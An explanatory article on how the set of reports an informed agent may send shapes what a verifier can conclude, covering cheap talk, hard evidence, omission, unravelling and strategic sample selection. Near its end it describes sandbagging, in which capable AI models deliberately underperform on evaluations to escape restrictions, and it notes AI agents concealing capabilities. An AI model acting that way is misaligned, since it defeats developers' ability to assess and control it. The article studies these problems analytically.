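# How the range of messages an agent may send affects what a verifier can certify

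## What does a verifier certify when it accepts an agent's report?

Verification by report means trying to establish a fact from the account of someone who knows it and may gain by distorting it. For example, a buyer reads a seller's inspection report, a drug regulator reads a company's account of its own trial, or a programmer reads an AI system's summary of code it has just written. The reader can check some of the account and has to trust the rest. Economists study the problem as a game between a sender and a receiver, computer scientists as an exchange between a prover and a verifier, and statisticians as the testing of goods before acceptance. In every version, somebody has to decide which reports the informed party may send, from a ticked box to free-form text, and that decision changes what the reader can safely conclude.

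### Ten components and three ways to report on them

Suppose a seller has inspected a pump's ten numbered components and knows which are sound and which are faulty. A buyer wants to establish that all ten are sound. The seller is the *agent*. The buyer is the *verifier*, who reads the agent's report, checks what they can, and accepts or rejects it. The *type* is what the agent knows and the verifier does not, here the list of ten results. Each component has two possible results, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 types.

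The *message space* is the set of reports that the rules permit. The buyer might offer the seller any of these:

- a box beside the words "all ten components are sound", which the agent ticks or leaves empty;
- a table with one row per component, each to be filled with "sound" or "faulty";
- a blank page, on which the agent writes what it likes.

The box allows two messages, and the table allows 1,024, one for each type. The page allows too many to count. The table is a *structured report* because the verifier fixed its fields in advance. The page is a *free-form report* because the agent chooses its topics and wording.

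A *certificate* is what the verifier may conclude after accepting a report under a stated rule. The definition includes the rule because a tick that nobody checks supports a much weaker conclusion than a tick followed by an inspection. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, uses "warrant" for a similar idea, a statement, separate from the verdict, of what was guaranteed and on what grounds.

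### How strong is the certificate?

The *strength* of a certificate is how much acceptance rules out, and there are two ways to measure it. Suppose the verifier accepts if the agent has ticked the box and re-inspection finds that three components, drawn at random after the tick, are sound. Assume that re-inspection makes no mistakes and that every agent ticks the box to get the sale.

If exactly one component is faulty, the draw misses it 70% of the time. This is the *false acceptance rate*, the probability that the verifier accepts when the property does not hold. It falls to about 47% with two faulty components and about 8% with five. Engineers plot figures like these as an operating characteristic curve, usually with the percentage of defective items on the horizontal axis. According to *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, test planners use the curve to see how much testing a given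 level of risk requires.

The other measure is the verifier's belief after accepting. Let π be the share of pumps that are sound in all ten components, h the probability that the verifier accepts such a pump, and f the false acceptance rate. Bayes' rule then gives

belief after acceptance = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f).

If every bad pump has exactly one fault, f is 0.7 and h is 1. When nine pumps in ten are sound, acceptance raises the verifier's belief that a pump is sound from 90% to about 93%. When only half are sound, it raises that belief from 50% to about 59%, even though the rule and the false acceptance rate are the same. A verifier that knows nothing about the market can work out the false acceptance rate but not how likely an accepted pump is to be sound.

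The false acceptance rate, f, depends on the sellers as well as the test. If only one in five sellers of a bad pump is willing to tick the box falsely, f drops to 14%, and the verifier's belief in the half-and-half market rises to 88%. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) gives the same formula, with the probability that each type sends each message in place of h and f. The verifier's belief therefore depends on how agents of every type behave, not just on the message it receives.

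A verifier could get a false acceptance rate of zero by rejecting everyone, so any rule must also let an honest agent pass when the agent's pump is in order. Computer scientists call this requirement completeness, and they call the limit on false acceptance soundness. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good lot the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. A badly chosen message space can violate completeness even when every check is perfect. Suppose the box reads "all ten original components are sound" and a mechanic has replaced component 4 with an equivalent part from another maker. An honest seller cannot tick the box, even though the pump is fine, because one component is no longer original.

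### What "richer" can mean

People who call one format richer than another may mean that it permits more messages. The number of messages matters most when the check is fallible, because each additional claim an agent is allowed to try is another chance for a false one to pass by luck.

They may instead mean finer detail about the same subject. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) formalizes this. An agent of type θ may send any closed set of types that contains θ, and sending the set m amounts to proving "my type is in m". The messages range from {θ}, which only type θ can send and which reveals everything, to the set of all types, which every type can send and which reveals nothing. For a pump whose only fault is in component 7, the permitted messages would include "only component 7 is faulty", "at most two components are faulty" and "this pump has ten components". All three are true, but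 the buyer learns far more from the first than from the last.

They may instead mean freedom to choose which subjects to address. A seller filling in the table must say something about component 7, but a seller given the page could fill it with remarks on the other nine components and the paintwork.

Adding permitted messages can let an agent reveal more, but it can also let the agent withhold more. The ten-row table has two permitted entries per row, and so 1,024 possible messages. Adding a third entry to every row raises the number to 3¹⁰ = 59,049, whatever the new entry is. If it splits "faulty" into "minor fault" and "serious fault", an honest table gives the verifier more information than before. If it is a blank, the seller of the pump with the bad seventh component can return nine true entries and leave the seventh blank. A sceptical verifier may read the blank as bad news, which is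 the starting point of the economists' argument for full disclosure of hard evidence. Since counting messages doesn't distinguish the two changes, it seems better to ask what each new message lets an agent reveal and what it lets the agent avoid revealing.

### Hard evidence and cheap talk

A tick is *cheap talk*, meaning that any type can send it at no cost. If every seller ticks and the buyer never checks, h and f are both 1, and the formula above gives π, the buyer's initial belief. But Sobel points out that a fully honest report can be an equilibrium when the two sides want the same thing. In the standard model of diverging interests, which he built with Vincent Crawford, full revelation is impossible, though some information can still get through.

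*Hard evidence* is a message that only types for which it is true can send. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2017) gives the example of a house deed with the agent's name on it, which proves that the agent is one of the types who own a house. The paper requires evidence to be true, meaning that an agent can only present evidence for a set of types that includes its own. It also requires evidence to be consistent, meaning that any type a document does not rule out could also have presented that document.

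Another convenient assumption, which economists call normality, is that an agent can present all the evidence it has. Reporting rules often violate it. Suppose a pump has ten components, a tamper-proof test rig prints a slip for each sound one, and the buyer's form has room for three attachments. The seller of a flawless pump then holds ten slips but can submit only three, which a seller whose pump has seven faulty components could match.

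In this kind of model, the messages an agent can send depend on the truth. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) is an early treatment. Usually the agent can understate what it has but not overstate it. *Implementation with Evidence* (Kartik and Tercieux, 2011) describes workers whose pay depends on their output. A worker can certify less output than there is, by not bringing all of it, but cannot certify more. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) applies the same asymmetry to AI agents, which in its model can conceal a capability they have but cannot fake one they lack. Hard evidence therefore prevents an agent from misleading the verifier with a false claim, but the agent can still mislead by withholding.

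### Misleading without a false statement

Suppose again that component 7 is cracked and the other nine are sound. Under Sobel's definitions, "all ten are sound" is a lie, because the true type is outside the set that the words describe. "At least eight are sound" is true, and "component 7 is faulty and the rest are sound" is the whole truth. Sobel's definition of lying doesn't depend on the speaker's intentions, though many philosophers' definitions do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* reports that no definition is universally accepted. The dispute matters less to a verifier than to a moralist, because accepting a pump with a cracked component is a false acceptance whatever the seller intended.

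An agent can also mislead while telling the truth. *Omission* is leaving a relevant fact out of a report that contains no false statement, as when the seller describes only nine of the ten components. *Framing* is wording or ordering true statements so that the reader forms a more favourable belief. The seller might open with "nine of ten components passed without remark" and mention near the end that component 7 "would benefit from attention at the next service", which a hurried buyer may miss. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* reproduces a passage in which the philosopher Ellin likewise counts misleading truths and deliberate withholding as deception rather than lying.

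Sobel makes the idea of deception exact. A message m is deceptive if some other available message n would have left the reader closer to the truth, in the sense that

belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × ρ,

where p is less than 1 and ρ is a belief that gives the true type no weight at all. Take the market in which nine pumps in ten are sound and the rest have one fault, equally likely to be in any component. The seller reports, truthfully, that components 1 to 6 and 8 to 10 are sound. A buyer who takes those words at face value, and reads nothing into the silence, becomes about 99% sure that the whole pump is sound. The whole truth would have brought that figure to zero. So p is about 0.01, and ρ is the certainty that nothing is wrong.

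Some readers will find this definition too broad because it compares a message with the best alternative rather than with silence. A partial report can therefore count as deceptive even when it leaves the reader better informed than no report would. Sobel accepts this consequence and notes that the US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines treat omission as potentially deceptive.

### Why checking every sentence does not find an omission

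Suppose the buyer could check any sentence in the report instantly and without error. If the seller has to fill in all ten rows of the table, this is enough, because a seller whose component 7 is cracked must either admit it or make a false entry that the check will catch. On the open page it is not enough, because deleting sentences from a true report leaves the remaining sentences true, so the report still passes however much the agent cuts. If the buyer accepts any page that passes the check and mentions no fault, the seller of the cracked pump can always get a report accepted by leaving out the crack.

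An omission is a relation between the report and the facts it should have covered, so a verifier cannot detect one by checking each sentence on its own. It also needs a list of those facts from another source. Kekatos and colleagues make a similar point about public claims. A quotation can be accurate word for word but lack the sentence that qualified it, and a real statistic can be attached to the wrong population. In the 121 works they reviewed, they found no criterion under which splitting a claim into small, checkable pieces preserves its truth.

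AI systems have the same difficulty detecting misleading messages. *RCMN* (2026), a benchmark of misleading public messages, tested models that saw only a claim and some context. The models could often tell how readers would interpret a message, but were considerably less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when the answer depended on omitted information. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) addresses omissions by comparing an article with outside context and reconstructing the missing fact in words.

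Having the full list helps, though perhaps less than one would expect. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged 71.2% on the F1 score, which penalises both missed gaps and invented ones. On code changes, no model got above 40%. The three models tested on the reverse task, finding foreign lines inserted into poems, scored close to 99.5%. Marking each gap with a visible placeholder raised performance by 35.7% on average. None of these models is newer than the first half of 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The gain from placeholders is more useful to anyone designing a form, because an empty row in a table is such a placeholder.

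The verifier also cannot rely on an agent's apparent candour. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) models a setting in which some agents always reveal everything, and readers discount their messages less. Strategic agents therefore imitate them by including some evidence that looks unfavourable. A seller who volunteers a scratch on the casing may be honest, or may be mentioning it to make the silence about component 7 less suspicious.

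### What open prose gives and takes away

The table is not always the better format. Suppose the seller reaches component 9 and notices that the pressure gauge has drifted, so the earlier readings mean very little. The table has ten rows and no place to report the drift. An honest seller must either enter results it no longer trusts or leave rows blank and look evasive. On an open page, it can explain the problem in one sentence, and the buyer then knows to ask for a new inspection.

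The table's certificate is also limited, because ten true entries establish only that ten components are sound, and a pump with ten sound components can still have a misaligned shaft. Kekatos and colleagues warn that a certificate can be perfectly sound and still answer "a question nobody asked". An honest agent writing prose can point out when this happens, but a deceptive one can mislead without writing anything false, by choosing what to discuss and mentioning a crack only in the last paragraph.

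Whether the page or the table works better depends on how often something important doesn't fit in the table and how many agents want to mislead. A buyer dealing with a trusted engineer and an unfamiliar machine has good reason to ask for the page, while one who buys the same model every week from strangers would probably do better with the table.

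## When do more permitted messages make the certificate stronger?

Economists usually say that permitting more messages strengthens the certificate when those messages let the agent prove more, because a verifier who treats silence as bad news can then learn the whole truth. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, which economists now call *unravelling*.

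### The argument with four quality levels

Suppose pumps come in four quality levels, 1 to 4, all equally common. The seller knows its pump's level and can prove any true statement about it. The buyer pays according to the level it expects, so every seller wants the buyer to expect as high a level as possible.

If no seller proved anything, the buyer would expect the average level, 2.5. The seller of a level 4 pump always proves its level, because any message shared with lower levels would leave the buyer's estimate below 4. The average of the remaining levels is below 3, so the level 3 seller gains by proving "at least 3". The buyer concludes that the level is exactly 3, because a level 4 seller would have proved more. The level 2 seller then has the same reason to prove "at least 2". Only level 1 sellers have nothing to gain from proving their level, so the buyer infers level 1 when a seller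 proves nothing.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, show that the buyer learns the true level in every equilibrium of this game. The buyer assumes the lowest level at which the message could have been sent. Vagueness therefore doesn't raise the price, since "level 2, 3 or 4" earns the same price as "level 2".

Now suppose the rules allow only silence or "pass", and a seller can send "pass" only if its pump is level 3 or 4. Sellers at both levels send it. The buyer expects a level of 3.5 after a pass and 1.5 after silence. The level 4 seller would like to prove that its pump is level 4 but has no message that does so, so the unravelling stops after one step.

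How much the buyer loses depends on what it needs to certify. If it needs at least level 3, the box certifies this perfectly, with no false acceptances. If it needs level 4, accepting every pass lets in all the level 3 pumps. The false acceptance rate is then one in three, and only half of the accepted pumps are good enough. The extra messages therefore strengthen only the level 4 certificate.

### Which messages the argument needs

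A seller could make 15 different statements about which levels are possible, but the argument needs only four: "at least 1", "at least 2", "at least 3" and "at least 4". According to Ben-Porath and colleagues, full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome in this game exactly when, for every type t, the set M(t) of messages that t can send includes one that no lower type can send. Such a message proves that the seller's type is at least t.

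This condition assumes that everyone wants to look like a higher type. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, study a wider set of games in which players can disclose evidence before they act. For one class of these games, they show that a fully revealing equilibrium exists exactly when the available evidence is rich enough. Roughly, each type must be able to send evidence that the types wishing to pass for it cannot.

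The same permitted statements about the same facts can work for selling pumps but be useless for insuring them, because the purpose of a report determines which owners want to pass for which others. Suppose the same pump owners are claiming on their insurance, so each wants the pump to look as bad as possible. With the four "at least" messages, every owner says "at least 1", and the insurer is left with the average of 2.5. The insurer needs "at most" messages instead.

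### Can the verifier simply ask for the type?

A buyer might prefer to ask for the level directly and write an acceptance rule under which the seller does best by answering truthfully. Economists justify this shortcut with the *revelation principle*. If any agent can claim to be any type, a verifier that asks for the type and gives agents no reason to lie can achieve anything it could with a more elaborate set of messages.

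The principle can fail when a check catches some false claims and misses others. Green and Laffont gave a condition under which it survives, the *nested range condition*, and *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) describes that condition as both necessary and sufficient. In words, if one type can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, then the first can pass for the third too. In symbols, let C(t) be the set of types that t can claim to be. The condition is that

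if s ∈ C(t), then C(s) ⊆ C(t).

Suppose the buyer's inspection catches overstatements of two or more levels but misses overstatements of one. Level 1 can then pass for level 2, and level 2 can pass for level 3, but level 1 cannot pass for level 3, so the condition fails.

The buyer wants to accept sellers at levels 3 and 4. If it accepts claims of 3 and above, level 2 sellers overstate their level and are accepted too. If it accepts only claims of 4, level 3 sellers overstate, level 4 sellers tell the truth, and nobody else can claim 4. The second rule accepts exactly the sellers the buyer wants, but only because level 3 sellers exaggerate. A rule under which every seller tells the truth can't do as well, because it would have to accept the claim "3", which level 2 sellers can also make. When the buyer accepts a claim of "4", it can conclude only that the seller is at least level 3.

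*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best rule of this kind is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, so no known algorithm stays fast on every case as the problem grows. This holds even with just two outcomes, such as accept and reject, and agents who all prefer the same outcome.

The matching condition for documents is *evidentiary normality*, which the buyer's three-attachment form violated. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, define it by requiring each type t to have a message m* in M(t) such that

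if m* ∈ M(s), then M(t) ⊆ M(s).

Anyone who can send t's fullest message can also send every other message t can send, so no further message from t would distinguish t from them.

Normality implies the nested range condition if "claiming to be t" means sending t's fullest message. An agent who can send that message can also send every message t can send, including the fullest message of any type t could pass for.

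Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example where normality fails, in which a pianist has time to play only one piece. The pianist may be able to play only classical music, only blues, both or neither. One who can play both can't prove it with a single piece. If the four types are equally common and those who can play both choose at random, a pianist who performs a classical piece has only a one-in-three chance of also being able to play blues.

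A conversation can partly make up for this. Bull and Watson show that, without normality, it is enough to consider three-stage procedures in which the agent sends a message, gets a reply and then presents evidence. The pianist could claim to play both styles and let the listener pick one by tossing a coin. A pianist who claims both but can play only classical music will fail half the time.

Bull and Watson also argue that normality is common in practice, but *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) calls it an idealization in which agents can present evidence without limits on time or anything else.

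### When silence has an innocent explanation

In the four-level example, every seller has proof of its pump's quality. In 1985 Ronald Dye studied what happens when some agents have no proof. Suppose half the sellers at each level have an inspection report and the other half don't. The buyer can't tell a seller who has no report from one who is hiding a bad report.

Sellers with a report for a level 3 or 4 pump still disclose it. Those with a report for level 1 or 2 keep quiet and mix with the sellers who have no report. The silent group then consists of half of all sellers, whose pumps average 2.5, plus an eighth of all sellers at level 1 and another eighth at level 2. The buyer's estimate after silence is

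(½ × 2.5 + ⅛ × 1 + ⅛ × 2) / (½ + ⅛ + ⅛) ≈ 2.17.

Since 2 is less than 2.17 and 3 is more, no seller wants to change its behaviour. Ben-Porath and colleagues write the general condition as

v\* = E[v(t) | t has no evidence or v(t) ≤ v\*],

where v(t) is the quality the verifier cares about and v\* is its estimate after silence. They report that exactly one value of v\* satisfies it. Agents with evidence of anything better than v\* disclose, and those with anything worse keep quiet.

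Silence becomes more informative as reports become more common. Once more than two-thirds of sellers have a report, the level 2 sellers disclose too. When 90% have one, buyers value a silent seller's pump at about 1.46, so a seller with a level 4 pump and no report gets an even lower price than before, though it has hidden nothing.

One additional message can restore unravelling here. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* finds a common pattern in models of this kind: full disclosure fails when the verifier doesn't know how much evidence the agent has and the agent cannot prove that it has no more. If the inspection company will confirm which sellers never ordered a report, those sellers prove it and get 2.5. A level 2 seller with a report can no longer pass for one of them, so it discloses too.

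How long an agent has been silent also matters. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model of Hyun Song Shin's in which a company's manager may receive proof that a project has succeeded or failed, and reveals only successes. Suppose the project has even odds of success and proof arrives with probability one half in each quarter. Investors put the chance of success at one in three after one silent quarter and one in five after two. Proving success late therefore raises the share price more than proving it early.

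### When proving more gains the agent nothing

Unravelling also needs a verifier who rewards every improvement in its estimate, but many verifiers can only accept or reject. Suppose again that every seller can prove its pump's level, and that the buyer accepts any pump whose expected level is at least 2.4. If no seller proves anything, the buyer expects a level of 2.5 and accepts every pump. The level 4 seller has no reason to prove its level, because the buyer already accepts its pump. The buyer therefore also accepts the level 1 and 2 pumps, even though every seller could have proved its level.

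In another equilibrium, the buyer assumes that a silent seller is level 1, and the level 3 and 4 sellers prove their quality. The buyer can produce this equilibrium by announcing beforehand that it will reject anyone who doesn't prove at least level 3. With an accept-or-reject decision, allowing sellers to prove their quality isn't enough, so the acceptance rule has to require proof.

With more than two possible decisions, agents can withhold information in less obvious ways. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a seller whose product is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 1. The buyer takes the product with an add-on if expected quality is at least 0.75, the product alone if it is at least 0.5 but below 0.75, and nothing otherwise. The seller earns 1 for the product with the add-on and, in one version of the example, 0.5 for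 the product alone.

If every seller revealed its exact quality, only the top quarter would sell the bundle. In the seller's best equilibrium, sellers whose quality is above about 0.69 or between 0.25 and about 0.31 all truthfully state that their quality lies in one of those two ranges. The average quality across the two ranges is exactly 0.75, so the buyer takes the bundle. A seller at 0.9 has no reason to send a different message, since it already gets the best result, and a seller at 0.6 couldn't raise the buyer's estimate to 0.75 even by proving its exact quality. The seller's average profit is 0.5625, compared with 0.375 under full disclosure.

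Shishkin and colleagues contrast this with Milgrom's result that every equilibrium is fully revealing when the buyer can purchase any fraction of the product. More precise messages may therefore be of little help to a verifier with only a few options.

Sometimes full disclosure would hurt the agent. *From Design to Disclosure* considers a buyer who can prove how much a product is worth to them before the seller names a price. A buyer who proves that it is worth exactly $900 will be charged $900 and gain nothing from the purchase. The paper shows that in settings like this, voluntary disclosure can lead to anything from full revelation to none. Equilibrium payoffs can come arbitrarily close to any pair that the two sides could get if the agent had committed in advance to a way of revealing information.

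### How a new proof changes the other messages

Adding a proof changes the meaning of silence, even for agents who can't use the proof. If none of the four types of seller has any evidence, silence is worth 2.5. If level 4 sellers can prove their level and do so, silence is worth 2. If level 3 sellers also prove theirs, it drops to 1.5.

This can hurt agents the verifier would want to accept. Suppose again that the buyer accepts at an estimate of 2.4 and that only level 4 has a proof. If level 4 sellers use it, the buyer rejects everyone else, including the level 3 sellers, whose pumps are good enough. The false acceptance rate falls to zero, but the buyer rejects half of the pumps that deserve acceptance.

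*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a related problem where the agent privately decides what to investigate before reporting. Making more claims verifiable can leave the agent worse off on average, because the verifier can't see what the agent investigated and may read some of the other messages less favourably. This cannot happen if the agent can already prove something better than the verifier's starting belief. In that case, the verifier learns everything the agent found out, but the agent still chooses what to investigate.

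That choice can make finer proofs bad for the verifier. Suppose half of all pumps are sound, tests are free, and the buyer accepts any pump that is at least 70% likely to be sound. If the seller can prove any test result, it will choose a test that either shows the pump to be faulty or leaves it exactly 70% likely to be sound. About 71% of pumps get the second result, and 30% of those are faulty. The buyer therefore accepts about 43% of all faulty pumps, which is the false acceptance rate.

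If the only result the seller can prove is that a pump is certainly sound, a 70% result is no longer useful, so the seller tests thoroughly and the false acceptance rate is zero. Escudé finds that formats in which only the best possible news is credible are best for the verifier. This finding depends on testing being free. If a conclusive test were expensive, some sellers of sound pumps might not run one.

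### Simple and rich languages

*Simple versus rich language in disclosure games* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2017) compares two message spaces. Under the simple language, an informed agent reveals either its exact type or nothing. Under the rich language, it can report any closed interval that contains its type, such as "between 2 and 4". Some agents don't know their type, and some readers are naive about what they are told.

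They prove that the rich language gives a higher average payoff to informed agents and to strategic readers, who allow for the agent's motives. The simple language is better for naive readers and uninformed agents. The choice between them therefore depends partly on who will read the report.

All of these effects can occur with the four pump levels. Suppose 80% of sellers know their level and can prove it, and half of buyers are naive, reading silence as 2.5 and any other statement as the average of the levels it allows. Sellers don't know which kind of buyer they face. Under the simple language, informed sellers at levels 1 and 2 stay silent. Under the rich language, a level 2 seller says "at least 2". A naive buyer takes that to mean 3, while a strategic buyer works out that the level is 2.

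The strategic buyer gains because sellers of level 2 pumps no longer stay silent. The naive buyer loses because it now overestimates a level 2 pump by a whole level instead of half a level. It also reads the level 3 seller's "at least 3" as 3.5. Informed sellers' average payoff, measured as the buyer's expected estimate, rises from about 2.83 to 2.97. Uninformed sellers' payoff falls from about 2.17 to 2.13, because strategic buyers lower their estimate of silent sellers' pumps once the level 2 sellers leave that group. Laboratory experiments test how often people fail to distrust silence.

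### Evidence that works in only one direction

Some claims can be proved if they are true but can't be disproved if they are false. A person who can play the piano can prove it by playing a sonata, but banging randomly on the keys proves nothing, because anyone can do it. Bull and Watson give the example of an archaeologist who may have found a rare coin. An archaeologist who has the coin can show it or hide it. A court can't search every possible hiding place, so nothing the archaeologist presents will prove that there is no coin.

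Whether permitting more messages helps the verifier depends on what the agent wants. A pianist looking for work will play the sonata if they can, so a listener can infer that an applicant who doesn't play it can't. A pianist trying to get out of performing at a wedding will bang on the keys. If half of all guests can play and all of them would rather not, everyone will bang on the keys, and the listener will still think each guest has a 50% chance of being able to play. Letting the guests play more pieces won't help, because a player can imitate anything a non-player does. It is therefore easier to certify that someone can play than that they can't.

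Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the same structure to AI systems. Developers often test a model's abilities before deciding what it may do. In the paper, one type ranks at least as high as another if it can pass every evaluation the other can. Researchers call deliberate underperformance by a capable model *sandbagging*.

In Bergemann and colleagues' simplified model of sandbagging, a designer evaluates an AI model and then chooses which actions to permit. If more capable models are also less biased, meaning their aims are closer to the designer's, the designer does as well as if it knew each model's capability and bias. It can give more freedom to models that demonstrate ability, because weaker, more biased models can't fake that ability. If more capable models are more biased, the designer would like to restrict them, but they can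 avoid the restriction by performing like weaker ones. Evaluation then doesn't help, and the designer can do no better than permit the same set of actions for every model.

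## When does freedom to choose what to show make the certificate weaker?

The unravelling argument works only if the seller can prove everything that matters to the buyer. A buyer with time to look at only three components can't receive that much proof, and someone has to choose which three. If the seller chooses, it will show three sound ones whenever it has them.

In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) ask how much of this choice to leave to the agent. In their model, the agent can verifiably disclose some but not all of its information. They show that, under certain circumstances, limiting the agent's choice makes disclosures more informative and so improves decisions. The ten-component pump shows how this can happen and what it depends on.

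### Three components out of ten

Suppose each of the ten components is sound with probability one half, independently of the others. The seller knows which are sound and wants the buyer to expect as many sound components as possible. The buyer will see exactly three and can tell without error whether each is sound.

If the buyer picks the three and all are sound, it learns nothing about the other seven. It expects half of those to be sound, so it estimates that 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 of the ten are sound.

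If the seller picks which components to show, three sound ones prove only that the pump has at least three. Of the 1,024 types, 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 have fewer than three sound components, so the seller can show three sound ones about 94.5% of the time. The other 968 types have an average of 5,020/968, or about 5.19, sound components, compared with the 5 that the buyer expected before seeing any.

| | Buyer picks | Seller picks |
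|---|---|---|
| Chance that all three are sound | 12.5% | 94.5% |
| Estimate if all three are sound | 6.5 | 5.19 |
| Average estimate otherwise | 4.79 | 1.79 |

A faulty component lowers the buyer's estimate much more when the seller chooses which components to show. A seller who shows two sound components and a faulty one would have shown a third sound one if it had one, so the buyer knows that exactly two of the ten are sound. If the buyer picks the three components itself and finds two sound and one faulty, it still expects 5.5 of the ten to be sound.

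How much the seller's freedom to choose weakens the certificate depends on what the buyer wants to certify. Suppose the buyer accepts a pump whenever the three components shown are sound. If the seller picks them, acceptance perfectly certifies that at least three components are sound, because a pump passes exactly when it has at least three sound components. But acceptance is nearly worthless for certifying that at least seven are sound, because every qualifying pump passes and so do 93% of the rest. If the buyer picks instead, only about 7.5% of the pumps with fewer than seven sound components pass, but the buyer also rejects 64% of the pumps that qualify.

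### An intermediate amount of choice

It may not always be best for the buyer to pick. We can compare the rules by their average squared error, the squared gap between the buyer's estimate and the true number of sound components, averaged over all pumps. This error is 2.5 with no report, 1.75 if the buyer picks three components, and 1.89 if the seller picks from all ten. The difference between the last two is small because the buyer learns so much from the rare failures when the seller picks.

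Now suppose the buyer names six components and lets the seller show any three of them. The average squared error drops to about 1.42, the lowest for any list length from three, which gives the seller no choice, to ten, which gives it too much. About a third of sellers can't find three sound components among the six, so the buyer learns something from a pass, and a seller who fails reveals exactly how many of the six are sound.

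### What the choice of components reveals

These figures assume that the buyer infers nothing from which components the seller picked. That is reasonable if a seller with more than three sound components chooses among them at random.

Suppose instead that both sides expect the seller to show its three lowest-numbered sound components. A seller who shows 2, 5 and 9 then reveals that 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 are faulty. The buyer is unsure only about component 10, so its estimate is 3.5. A seller who shows 1, 2 and 3 gets an estimate of 6.5. No seller gains by breaking the custom, because replacing a sound low-numbered component with a higher-numbered one lowers the estimate.

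Under this custom the average squared error is about 1.03, far lower than when the buyer picks. The seller is still free to show any three components, but the buyer can now infer a lot about the others from that choice. So the damage in the earlier calculation comes from the buyer's inability to interpret the seller's choice. Both sides can easily follow the order of a numbered parts list, but a free-form description of an unfamiliar machine usually has no such obvious order, and a buyer who reads that the bearings are excellent has little idea what the seller considered mentioning instead.

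### Sending the best sample

An agent may also choose among many samples of its work. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019), in *When Samples Are Strategically Selected*, describe a professor who wants the head of department to interview a job candidate. The head can read only a few of the candidate's papers. The professor knows all the papers and chooses which ones the head reads, but can't forge or alter them. The head announces an acceptance rule beforehand, and the professor chooses papers with that rule in mind.

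Suppose each candidate has 50 papers and the head reads one. In one of their examples, 5% of a good candidate's papers are excellent, compared with 0.5% of a bad candidate's. The head learns almost nothing from a paper drawn at random, because it will nearly always be ordinary even if the candidate is good. If the professor instead searches all 50 papers for an excellent one to show, and the head accepts any candidate who has one, good candidates pass about 92% of the time and bad ones 22%.

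In the next example, excellent papers are common, making up 95% of a good candidate's papers and 5% of a bad candidate's. If the paper is chosen at random, the test now works well and accepts 95% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones. If the professor picks the paper, nearly all the good candidates pass, but so do 92% of the bad ones, because even a bad candidate with 50 papers usually has at least one that is excellent.

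Zhang and colleagues suggest remedying this by adding a requirement unrelated to quality, such as asking for a paper whose 42nd letter is a vowel. If one paper in 20 meets the requirement, a candidate with 50 papers has only two or three to offer. Good candidates then pass about 91% of the time (their paper gives 92%) and bad ones about 12%. The head should announce the requirement late, so that nobody writes papers to fit it. This still works slightly worse than reading one paper at random, if the head can do that.

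When the agent has a very large number of samples and submits one, the best the verifier can do depends on a single number. Let r be the largest ratio, over all kinds of sample, between how often a good agent produces that kind and how often a bad agent does. If p is the share of good agents accepted and q the share of bad ones, then Zhang and colleagues show that the best rules satisfy

(1 − q)ʳ = 1 − p.

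In the example with common excellent papers, r is 0.95/0.05 = 19. A head who wants to accept 90% of good candidates must therefore accept about 11% of bad ones, however they word the requirement. Asking for more samples reduces errors quickly. With m samples, some rule keeps the error probability below exp(−½(1 − 1/√r)²m). For r = 19 and ten samples, this bound is about 5%.

With several samples, though, "send your best ones" may be the wrong request. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample, adapted here to pumps. A good pump never stalls in a trial, runs slowly 10% of the time and runs fast 90% of the time. A bad pump stalls in 80% of trials, runs slowly in 10% and runs fast in 10%. The seller runs three trials and submits two. A good pump has only two possible results, so three trials must include two slow results or two fast ones. The buyer can therefore accept only such a pair, and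 reject one slow result with one fast, without rejecting any good pump.

The buyer accepts two slow runs but rejects one fast and one slow, even though a fast run is better evidence than a slow one. Accepting mixed pairs would raise the share of bad pumps that pass from 5.6% to 10.4% without any benefit.

### When the best result tells the verifier more

The examples with rare and common papers don't show when selection helps in general. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) answers this for results that equal the true quality plus random noise. The agent sees k results and shows the best one, and the verifier knows k. The paper compares this with showing one result at random.

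Picking the best of k results inflates the reported result, but a verifier who knows k can subtract the average inflation. The certificate is then weaker if the best results are more spread out than ordinary ones, and stronger if they are less spread out. With normally distributed noise of variance 1, the best of ten results has a variance of about 0.34, so it is a more precise guide to quality than a random result. Extremely lucky draws are so rare under the normal distribution that the best results bunch together. Exponential noise of the same variance produces large positive errors much more often, and the best of ten then has a variance of about 1.55.

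The exact condition uses F(x), the probability that the noise in one result is at most x. The noise in the best of k results is at most x only if all k are, which has probability F(x)ᵏ. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that a larger k helps the verifier, across a broad class of decisions, if −log F is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. If −log F is log-convex, a larger k hurts. The dividing line is the Gumbel distribution, F(x) = exp(−e⁻ˣ), for which

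F(x)ᵏ = exp(−k e⁻ˣ) = F(x − log k).

Here selection moves every result up by log k and leaves the spread unchanged, so the verifier neither gains nor loses.

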